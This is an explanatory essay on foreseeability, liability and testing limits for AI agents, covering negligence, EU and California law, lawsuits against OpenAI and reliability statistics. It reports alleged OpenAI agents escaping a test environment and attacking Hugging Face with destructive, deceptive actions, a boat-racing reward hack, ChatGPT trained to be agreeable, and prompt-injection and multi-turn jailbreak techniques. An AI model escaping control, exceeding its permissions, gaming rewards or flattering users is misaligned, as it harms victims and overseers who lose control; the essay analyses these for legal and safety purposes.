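A firm doesn't have to prevent every harm it foresees. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. He reasoned that a precaution is due when its burden *B* is smaller than the probability of the accident *P* multiplied by the loss *L*:

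B < P × L

Suppose that 200 of the refund agent's 100,000 daily conversations concern a dangerous product, such as a kettle that gives off sparks. The retailer could pass these to a member of staff for $5 each. Left to itself, the agent tells one such customer in 500 to go on using the product. One in 50 of the customers who get this advice suffers an injury, which costs $200,000 on average. The probability of an injury is then 1/500 × 1/50, or one in 25,000 conversations, and the expected loss is

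P × L = $200,000 / 25,000 = $8

Passing one of these conversations to staff costs $5 and prevents $8 of harm, so a retailer that leaves them to the agent is negligent. This assumes that the staff never give the same bad advice. If they gave it half as often as the agent, passing on a conversation would prevent only $4 of harm, and the retailer would not be negligent for leaving it to the agent.

The formula gives a different answer for the other 99,800 conversations. If one in a hundred million such conversations leads to an injury, the expected loss is a fifth of a cent per conversation, far below the $5 cost of a human check. With about 36 million of these conversations a year, somebody will get hurt roughly every three years at that rate. Even if the retailer knows this and does nothing, it can still have taken reasonable care.

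Applying the formula requires a value for *P*. The retailer can read a sample of the agent's answers to measure how often it gives the bad advice. But it can mostly only guess how often the advice leads to an injury, because few customers write back to report a scald. If that fraction could be anywhere from one in ten to one in a thousand, the expected loss could be anywhere from $40 to 40 cents. The formula requires the $5 precaution at the high end of that range but not at the low end.

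For frontier models the range can be wider still. Under Hand's formula, a firm should adopt a $10 million safeguard against an accident that would cost $10 billion if the probability of the accident is above one in a thousand. Nobody has a record of such accidents that would distinguish a probability of one in a hundred from one in a hundred thousand, so this is uncertainty in Knight's sense. Hand himself wrote in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that one could in theory estimate the probability from statistics, but that the statistics were never available.

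Courts manage without an exact probability of harm by looking at other evidence, such as earlier accidents, warnings the firm received and safeguards so cheap that almost any probability would justify them. They also consider what other firms do, but following industry practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible device. An AI firm that shortens its safety tests because its rivals have shortened theirs could be held liable for the same reason.

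### Strict liability and the development-risk defence

Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm from a defective product however careful it was. European countries have applied a version of this rule since a 1985 directive. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces that version for products put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. When judging this, courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product and how any ability to keep learning affects it.

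Foreseeability matters again in an exemption that lawyers call the development-risk defence. A firm escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge "was not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". The directive's recitals, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, refer to the most advanced accessible knowledge, so the firm's own ignorance doesn't count. In a 1997 case on the older directive, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice illustrated the limit with a study published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer could not have been expected to find. AI research is seldom that hard to find. If an agent's memory led it to give harmful advice, its maker would be unlikely to escape liability by saying it hadn't read Shao and colleagues' paper.

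The meaning of "the defectiveness" is less clear for a system whose makers know that it sometimes goes wrong but can't tell when. Germany's Federal Court of Justice faced a similar problem in 1995, after a reused mineral-water bottle exploded because of a tiny crack. The bottler argued that no inspection could have found the crack. The court rejected the defence because everyone in the trade knew that reused bottles could crack and explode. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse a dangerous invented answer by showing that no test would have found that particular one. But another court might treat the two cases differently, because the fault was in one bottle, whereas a model's errors come from how its maker trained it.

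A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. The new directive removes this exemption for defects caused by software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, if the cause is within the manufacturer's control. A firm that can still send updates has that control. The development-risk defence also covers the whole period of control, so a firm that hosts a model has to keep up with research for as long as it runs the model. If the refund agent behaves safely in March but its growing memory makes it dangerous by June, its maker cannot rely on the March tests.

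Models released before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 rules, unless a later update or continued learning changes them substantially. Customers move to newer frontier models so quickly that this exception for older ones will soon matter little. National law may take longer to change. A directive generally gives one private party rights against another only after a state has written it into its own law. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung*, five days before the deadline, that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. States may remove the development-risk defence for particular kinds of product if they can show a public interest. States that had already abolished it, as Finland and Luxembourg did for all products under the old directive, may keep their rules.

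The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover lost money alone. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), firms that sell an agent under their own brand will therefore owe compensation for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. If the refund agent promised a customer money that never came, the customer would have to rely on other law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot wrongly answered the passenger's question about a refund. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

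Accidents during testing may also fall outside the directive, because a firm is exempt if it proves that it did not put the product on the market or into service. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026) explains in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents, some of them during tests, have revived the question of who should pay. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, which one Green member wanted to cover testing and development. Centre-right members answered that the EU already has the AI Act and needs less regulation.

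### Duties to look for risks before release

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires some firms to look for risks before anyone is harmed, whereas courts apply liability rules afterwards. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness, must identify "known and reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must also evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For instance, a manager might use an applicant-ranking tool to decide whom to dismiss.

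Neither phrase requires a complete list, but both presuppose that firms can reliably identify what is foreseeable. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating the misuse of frontier systems as immature, and report that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. A regulator trying to show that a firm missed a foreseeable misuse therefore has few established methods to compare the firm's work against.

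These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and moved the deadline for most stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). The deadline for other high-risk systems is August 2028. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the duties on high-risk systems excessive, and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments mostly provided extra time. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but the retailer must still tell customers that they are dealing with an AI, under a duty that took effect in August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

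Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, large-scale risks that arise from a model's advanced capabilities. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Firms can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also use a structured process to search for other risks, and write scenarios for each risk they identify. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how a firm should decide who owns each risk, who monitors it and who checks that work.

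California's SB 53 (2025), in force since January 2026, is narrower. It concerns any "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model that evades its developer's control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess such risks, including those from using models internally, and must follow the procedure they publish. SB 53 doesn't set a maximum level of risk, and smaller accidents fall outside its definition, however foreseeable.

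### How the states argue that OpenAI should have known

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given what OpenAI already knew. The state alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, knew that its models could take destructive and deceptive actions to finish a task, and still removed their safeguards for testing. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped the test environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

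The state argues both that the models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was predictable. These claims are compatible because OpenAI didn't have to predict which company its agents would attack, only that agents skilled at hacking might get out of a weak enclosure. The Mississippi employer was liable for the rat for the same reason. The figure of 80 is harder to assess, because only episodes from before July can show what OpenAI should have expected in July.

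No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). These steps count against the charge that OpenAI doesn't take the problem seriously, but they do less to show that the attack was unforeseeable, since a careful lab would expect a problem that every major lab has identified.

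California doesn't have to prove negligence, however. It accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of being a public nuisance, and asks for changes to the company's conduct, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. Evidence that the harm was foreseeable helps the state portray OpenAI as reckless, but its claim of deception depends more on whether the company's assurances about safe testing were true.

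Eight other states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October 2026 over ChatGPT's effects on its users. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they accuse OpenAI of failing to disclose known risks, including that the chatbot can reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice. The states allege that these harms arose because OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT agreeable so that users would trust it and use it more. If they can prove this, they can more easily argue that the harms were foreseeable, because a firm that trains a chatbot to agree with people should expect it to agree with some who are deluded.

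*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it has strong protections for young users and that "no system can be perfect". American law doesn't require perfection, so this is a fair answer to anyone who infers a defect from the harm alone, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI knew of particular risks and failed to disclose them.

### Whether liability discourages firms from looking

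All these suits rely on what OpenAI knew about its own systems. Florida, which sued in June 2026, accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. If an internal warning can become evidence in court, a firm may decide it is safer not to produce one. Critics of liability for unforeseen harm therefore argue that such liability makes firms search less for risks.

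Whether testing saves a firm money depends on the legal rule. Suppose a safety test costs $100,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault. The fault would cost $200,000 to fix and would otherwise cause $5 million of harm. A firm that tests expects to spend $100,000 plus a tenth of $200,000, or $120,000. The table compares this with the damages it expects to pay if it doesn't test.

| Liability rule | Cost with the test | Cost without the test |
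|---|---|---|
| The firm pays only for faults it knew about | $120,000 | $0 |
| Negligence, where victims can prove one time in five that a careful firm would have found the fault | $120,000 | $100,000 |
| Strict liability | $120,000 | $500,000 |

If firms are liable only for risks they knew about, they have a reason not to look for them. Negligence law is meant to avoid this by also covering risks a firm should have known about, but victims may struggle to prove what a test would have found when nobody ran it. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the risk, so it benefits from looking. The economist Steven Shavell made the general argument in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992).

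The last row assumes that every victim can prove her case. If only one in five could, strict liability would also cost the untested firm just $100,000. To address this, the new EU directive requires courts to presume a defect if a firm withholds relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

The development-risk defence partly restores the incentive not to look for faults. A firm gains nothing by remaining ignorant of what existing methods could reveal, but if it invents and publishes a better way to find hidden faults, it raises the standard it must meet. In the United States, punitive damages often depend on what a firm knew, so even under strict liability a firm has some reason not to look. By contrast, a firm can breach its duties under the AI Act and SB 53 by failing to assess a risk, even if nobody is hurt.

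## The argument that complete anticipation is impossible

Even a firm with every legal reason to look for faults will miss some. A stronger claim is that no firm could find them all, or know that it had, however long it looked. The argument for this claim has four premises:

1. The situations that a general-purpose system may meet have no fixed list.
2. Nobody can derive the system's behaviour in an untried situation from a specification, or read it off the model's weights.
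3. Users, attackers, other AI agents and later updates change the situation after release.
4. A list of risks cannot show that nothing is missing from it.

If these claims are true, a firm cannot establish through any finite effort before release that it has anticipated every failure. The retailer's list of ways the refund agent could fail might be complete by luck, but the retailer would have no way of knowing.

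### Situations without a list

A maximum length would make the number of possible emails finite, but a situation includes more than the email. Two customers may both write "my kettle never arrived" when only one is telling the truth, so the same email can require different answers. To list the situations, the retailer would have to list every combination of facts that could affect a refund. The maker of a general-purpose model has a harder task, because other firms reuse the model in industries the maker may know little about. Ziosi and colleagues observe that such models strain the standard techniques for finding hazards, which engineers developed for bounded systems with predictable behaviour.

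The retailer could narrow the permitted use by replacing email with a form that accepts only an order number and one of five reasons for the return. Customers could then no longer ask the agent for medical advice or paste in a page of hidden instructions. This is a real gain, provided the form enforces the limit. Instructing the agent to discuss only refunds is weaker, since customers can still write whatever they like and the agent may answer.

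But even very narrow tasks run into circumstances that nobody listed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten, even though it looks complete. The five reasons on the retailer's form probably don't include a flood at the courier's warehouse either. A firm that sells a general-purpose model also can't narrow it very far, because customers are paying for its wide range of uses.

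### Behaviour that nobody can derive

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, as proof that nobody can verify an AI system. The theorem applies to any property of a program's output that some programs have and others lack, such as never printing the word "refund". No single procedure can examine every possible program and always decide correctly whether it has such a property.

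The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the "refund" property. To find out whether some program X ever stops, she could write a new program that runs X, discards its output and then prints "refund". The new program prints the word exactly when X stops, so the checker would also solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

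The theorem rules out a single checker that works for all programs, but the retailer needs to check only one agent, and many individual programs are easy to verify. The proof also requires programs that can run forever, whereas a language model with a limited input does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces. In principle, someone could try every input, but with 100,000 word fragments to choose from, there are 10^500 possible messages of just 100 fragments, far too many to test. An agent that can use tools and write to memory without limit is closer to the programs in the theorem, but the theorem still doesn't rule out a proof about that particular agent.

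Engineers can sometimes use formal verification to prove that a system meets a specification for every input without testing each one. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used it to prove several safety properties of neural networks that help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 artificial neurons. A language model is harder to verify because it is far larger, and because someone has to write the specification. "Refund only customers who are telling the truth" wouldn't work, because an honest and a dishonest customer can send the same message. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, point out that checking a system against a specification depends on anticipating the full range of situations in which people will use it, and the retailer can't finish that list.

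Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's weights do, might reduce the need for a specification. If it succeeded completely, the retailer could work out what the agent would do in any situation the retailer thought of. The second premise, which describes the limits of present methods, would then be false. The conclusion would still hold, because the retailer would have to think of the situation first.

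### Changes after release

A test shows how the agent behaved with the messages, data and software it had at the time. Once the agent is public, fraudsters can study it. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes attackers who spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages and use each refusal as a hint about what to try next. Others use prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page or an attached invoice. This works because many AI systems don't reliably separate text they should obey from text they should only process. If the agent has a memory, it can also treat a false statement from one conversation as fact in later ones.

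Kasneci and Kasneci review other researchers' findings and don't estimate how often such attacks succeed against real products. But the premise requires only that such attacks can succeed, and fraudsters have a reason to keep trying. Customers' own AI assistants may also begin writing refund requests, and an assistant that found a successful wording could use it for thousands of people.

A firm can prevent some of these changes by closing the environment. If the retailer keeps the same version of the model, switches off its memory and blocks its access to the web, the agent that answers email in June will be the one it tested in March. But the retailer can't keep its customers from changing, and an agent no customer could reach would be useless. An agent that never changes also misses security fixes, and under the new EU directive its manufacturer can be liable if it lacks a necessary safety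 update. Firms can also be wrong about whether an environment is closed, as Anthropic was when a misunderstanding left its security tests connected to the internet.

### Estimating what a list leaves out

The retailer could compare its list with public databases of AI incidents. Ziosi and colleagues warn that many of these databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the incidents that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones. The databases also can't include a kind of incident that has never happened.

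Statisticians can nevertheless estimate how much a list leaves out without knowing what is missing. Turing devised the method while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose the retailer's testers record 1,000 failures and sort them into kinds, and 80 of the failures are of a kind that occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

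P(new) ≈ N₁ / N = 80 / 1,000 = 8%

where *N* is the number of findings and *N*₁ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once.

This works because 80 of the 1,000 findings have no other of their kind among the remaining 999. A finding removed at random therefore has an 8% chance of being new to a list of the rest, and the next finding should have about the same chance of being new to the full list.

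If the agent fails in 2% of conversations, it will fail about 2,000 times on its first day with 100,000 customers. About 160 of these failures will be of kinds that weren't on the retailer's list at release.

The estimate assumes that new failures come from the same mix of conversations as the old ones and that testers sort them in the same way. Christmas brings more gifts and more returns without receipts, so an estimate from a March test may be too low for December. Fraudsters violate the assumption more thoroughly, because they search for whatever the testers overlooked.

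The 8% also doesn't measure how serious the missing failures are. Most could be spelling mistakes, or one could be the fault that sets off $1 million of false refunds. The figure depends on how finely the testers sort their findings. If they used only six broad classes and saw each many times, *N*₁ and the estimate would both be zero, even though the agent would be the same.

The Good–Turing method is therefore useful for deciding whether to continue testing, but it can't show that a list of failures is complete. An estimate of 8% is evidence that the list is unfinished, but even if the estimate is zero, there may be failures too rare to have appeared in the sample.

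### Incomplete contracts

Economists, lawyers and sociologists reached similar conclusions about contracts, power stations and aircraft long before firms sold AI agents. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible circumstance. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, his published Nobel lecture, observes that real contracts are ambiguous and leave out important things. In 1983 he and Sanford Grossman began asking who has the right to decide matters that a contract leaves out. They called this right the *residual control right* and argued that the asset's owner holds it.

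Hart's example is a power plant that opens next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for pure coal. Coal has many possible impurities, and the parties can't specify them all in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the one that matters. The mine may then be entitled to supply high-ash coal, or it can demand a high price for cleaner coal. The plant couldn't have written the missing clause, but it could have foreseen that any gap in the contract would put the mine in a strong position. It can protect itself by buying the mine, but the mine's manager then has less reason to look for better ways of running it, because the plant can take some of the gains.

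The retailer can ask the same question about refund requests that its policy doesn't mention. The agent may decide them badly, but if staff decide them, customers wait longer and the retailer saves less money. The retailer can choose between the two options before release without knowing what the requests will be.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this theory to reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's actions in training. Designers leave gaps in these formulas for many of the same reasons that people leave gaps in contracts. They can't think of everything, adding detail takes more work, and they don't know how to express some goals. They may also plan to fill the gaps later, once they have learned more, in which case they have to weigh the risk of releasing early against the information they would gain by waiting. OpenAI, for example, rewarded a system for scoring points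 in a boat-racing game, and the system collected them by driving in circles and never finished the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also discuss a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward includes no penalty for breaking vases. A person with an equivalent contract would walk around the vase. Law and custom add unwritten terms to her contract, and she knows she may have to pay for the damage or lose her job.

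They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because workers bring their own interests to a contract, whereas designers choose a machine's goal. Language models also differ from the robot because they learned from human writing, so they will often fill a gap as a person would. But the retailer can't check in advance how its agent will fill a gap that nobody has noticed.

The leading criticism of the theory is that parties don't need to foresee events to write a good contract. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that only the payoffs matter. If the parties can assign probabilities to their possible gains and losses, they can write the contract in those terms and fill in the physical details later.

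They then need a way to make each other report the details honestly, and Hart describes one. Say the mine's manager announces that clean coal costs her $50 a ton to supply, but the plant thinks the true cost is $40. If the plant challenges her, she pays a large fine to a third party and gets an offer of $45 a ton. If she accepts, she shows that she lied, because she would lose money at $45 if her cost were really $50. The plant then receives the fine. If she refuses, the plant pays a fine too. The manager therefore does best to tell the truth from the start, and the plant does best to challenge her only if she lies.

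Hart replies that he knows of no real contract that uses such a mechanism, and concludes that people are less rational than the theory requires. Maskin and Tirole's distinction is still useful for AI, because limiting a loss doesn't always require foreseeing its cause. The retailer's daily cap on refunds works this way. A similar limit for leaked addresses would require a way to detect leaks and measure the harm.

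### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in some systems, however well people run them. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. According to Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), moisture from a blocked filter tripped the valves that controlled the flow of cold water. The backup valves were shut, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have warned the operators. A relief valve then stuck, but its indicator light suggested that it had worked. Each fault was minor and familiar, but together they left the operators struggling to understand what the reactor was doing.

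Perrow used "normal" to mean inevitable, not frequent. He thought such accidents were most likely in systems with both *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling*. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that operators don't expect or can't see. Tight coupling means that one event leads to the next so quickly and automatically that people have little chance to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because trouble in the sociology department is unlikely to spread quickly to physics.

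By Perrow's argument, even a complete list of component failures wouldn't be enough. The retailer might understand the agent, its memory, the payment system and the fraud filter separately and still miss a harmful combination of small faults. It could loosen the coupling by holding every refund for a day, to give staff time to notice a run of false ones. More safeguards don't always help, because they also add complexity. Perrow notes that tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown at Chernobyl.

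Kroll and colleagues object that people too readily blame famous disasters on unforeseeable interactions. They argue that organisations usually knew about the hazards and failed to act on them for social, political or economic reasons. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the rubber seals might fail. Downer cautions that warnings are much easier to recognise after an accident, when investigators know which of many small irregularities mattered. This is a good defence of the operators at Three Mile Island, but it does little to excuse managers who had heard about a specific danger.

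Perrow didn't class *Challenger*, Bhopal or Chernobyl as normal accidents, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. A firm that has identified a danger can't excuse ignoring it by saying that nobody can anticipate every danger.

### Epistemic accidents

Downer argues that some accidents, which he calls *epistemic accidents*, are unavoidable. They happen because engineers relied on an assumption that they had good reasons to believe but that proved false, rather than through an unlucky combination of small faults.

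His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot section of the fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. The pilots landed the plane, but a flight attendant died. Boeing had built the fuselage from small panels with straps around them, so that a crack would open one panel and go no further. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Boeing had also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice as many cycles as it expected in the aircraft's life, without producing a major crack.

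That test fuselage was new, properly bonded and dry. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had faulty bonding between its metal sheets and had spent years in warm, salty air. Tiny cracks formed along a row of rivets, then abruptly joined into one longer than 40 inches. Engineers knew about such cracks but believed they grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them in time.

Boeing had tested the factors its engineers thought important, chiefly the number of flights. Similarly, the refund agent's testers might vary the wording of requests and the price of goods but never the language, because they assume the agent applies the policy equally well in Spanish. If they are wrong, thousands of successful tests in English won't reveal it.

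An epistemic accident is also likely to happen again until someone corrects the mistaken belief. The coincidence at Three Mile Island might never recur, but Downer expects that if the Aloha aircraft had vanished into the sea, others would have failed in the same way. An AI model could repeat a failure faster, because all of its users rely on the same weights.

Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in innovative systems, where engineers have less experience. Aircraft makers were slow to replace aluminium with newer materials partly because they had spent decades learning how it fails. Frontier models lose half their revenue share in about twelve weeks, so their makers have much less time to learn from each model before selling the next. In the later book *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that even the most rigorous assessments of technologies such as nuclear reactors can contain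 undetectable errors.

This theory gives no clear test of whether a false belief was reasonable. American investigators blamed Aloha's maintenance programme, while the airline said it had followed the rules. Downer admits that readers may prefer a more conventional explanation of the accident and that firms could use his idea to escape blame. He answers that epistemic accidents must exist if no knowledge is certain and some accidents result from false beliefs. That is a sound reason to think they exist, but it doesn't show how common they are.

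Kroll and colleagues give an example of how hard the judgement can be. Developers of a healthcare model used the past cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias and still missed this. Using cost to measure illness might seem reasonable to a software engineer, but a specialist in unequal access to healthcare would probably have questioned it.

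### What the argument rules out

By this argument, a firm can't list every failure in advance, and it faces a similar limit with classes of failure. The retailer can build a safeguard for each class it has named, but it can't show that it has named them all unless it adds a class for "anything else".

The remaining risk can sometimes be bounded without listing every possible failure. The code for the retailer's $1 million daily cap can be short enough for a programmer to check or even formally verify. Neither fraudsters' manipulation of the agent nor an update to the model changes the payment system by itself. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend this separation for AI agents in general, with the model proposing actions and software outside it deciding whether to allow them. Medium-risk actions would need a person's confirmation, and high-risk ones would need independent verification.

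A cap also rests on assumptions, which can be wrong, as Boeing's were. If the limit resets at midnight, a fraudster can take $1 million just before midnight and another just after. If the agent can issue gift cards through a separate system, the cap doesn't cover them. But the retailer has only a few such assumptions to check, compared with more than a billion combinations of facts about refunds.

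A cap of this kind does not protect customers if the agent tells them to keep using a kettle that gives off sparks. A second program could screen the agent's answers, but it would have to recognise dangerous advice in wordings nobody had tried. For harms like this, the retailer's bound can be no better than its estimate of how often the agent gives dangerous advice and the screening program misses it.

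## What testing before release can and cannot show

The retailer can estimate how often its agent gives dangerous advice by trying it on test messages before release. If the retailer runs 3,000 tests and finds no dangerous advice, the agent may never give any, or it may do so too rarely for the tests to catch. A short calculation shows how high the rate could still be.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that the agent fails in any one conversation. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a bound with 95% confidence, the retailer finds the failure rate at which such a clean record would be only 5% likely:

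(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is one failure in 1,000 conversations, so at 100,000 conversations a day the agent could still fail 100 times a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 300,000 clean tests. If a person needs two minutes to check each one, that is 10,000 hours of work, or about five years for one full-time employee, while some outside testers of frontier models get only days to do their testing.

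The 95% means that if the agent failed more often than once in 1,000 conversations, at least 95% of such test runs would have caught a failure. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the agent fails less often than that. That chance also depends on what the retailer had reason to believe before testing.

If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the bound rises from about 100 failures a day to about 158. The retailer would probably fix the fault, but the 2,999 clean results came from the version of the agent before the fix. The fix could have introduced a new fault, and only further testing can show whether it did.

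The retailer can learn more from the same number of tests by aiming them at a particular danger. If 200 of its 100,000 daily conversations concern a dangerous product, a random sample of 3,000 will contain only about six such conversations. If all 3,000 tests concern dangerous products, the bound of one in 1,000 applies to those 200 conversations, so the agent could give dangerous advice at most about once every five days. This limit is 500 times lower than the one from a random sample, but the retailer can target only dangers it has already identified.

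### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which is stricter than aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Such a system fails about once in ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

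Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to record how quickly a program improves as programmers remove bugs and use the trend to predict later improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

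Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that testing improves software ever more slowly because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it makes less difference. Between the 40th and 130th failures of a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

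The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone.

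The retailer would have the same problem with a second program that screens the agent's answers. Suppose the agent gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 conversations about dangerous products, and the screening program misses dangerous advice one time in 100. If the two failed independently, dangerous advice would get through in one of every 100,000 of these conversations. But a message confusing enough to mislead the agent may also mislead the screening program, especially if both are language models trained on similar text. In the worst case, the screening program misses all the dangerous advice this agent gives, and the rate remains one in 1,000. The retailer therefore has to test the two together.

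Littlewood and Strigini also derived a simple rule for someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run without failure for a time *t*₀. The probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. If we count conversations instead of hours, an agent that has passed 3,000 tests without a failure has a 3,000/103,000 chance, or about 3%, of getting through its first day of 100,000 conversations without one.

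Most of the refund agent's mistakes don't need to be nearly this rare. A few thousand tests are enough to find out whether it misreads delivery dates once in a hundred conversations, and a retailer can tolerate a much lower rate than that. Testing is not enough when a single failure does great harm, or when the agent handles so many conversations that even a tiny failure rate produces many failures.

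### What driverless mileage can settle

Driverless cars are the best-known example of this problem. In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013, Americans died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that they matched this rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The distance is much shorter for more common harms.

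| Harm | Rate with human drivers, per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no such harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |

These distances assume a perfect record, which is unlikely. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would cause about three deaths in 275 million miles, and only about one such fleet in 20 would get that far without a death. If deaths occur, researchers need to see about 96 to measure the death rate to within 20%, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

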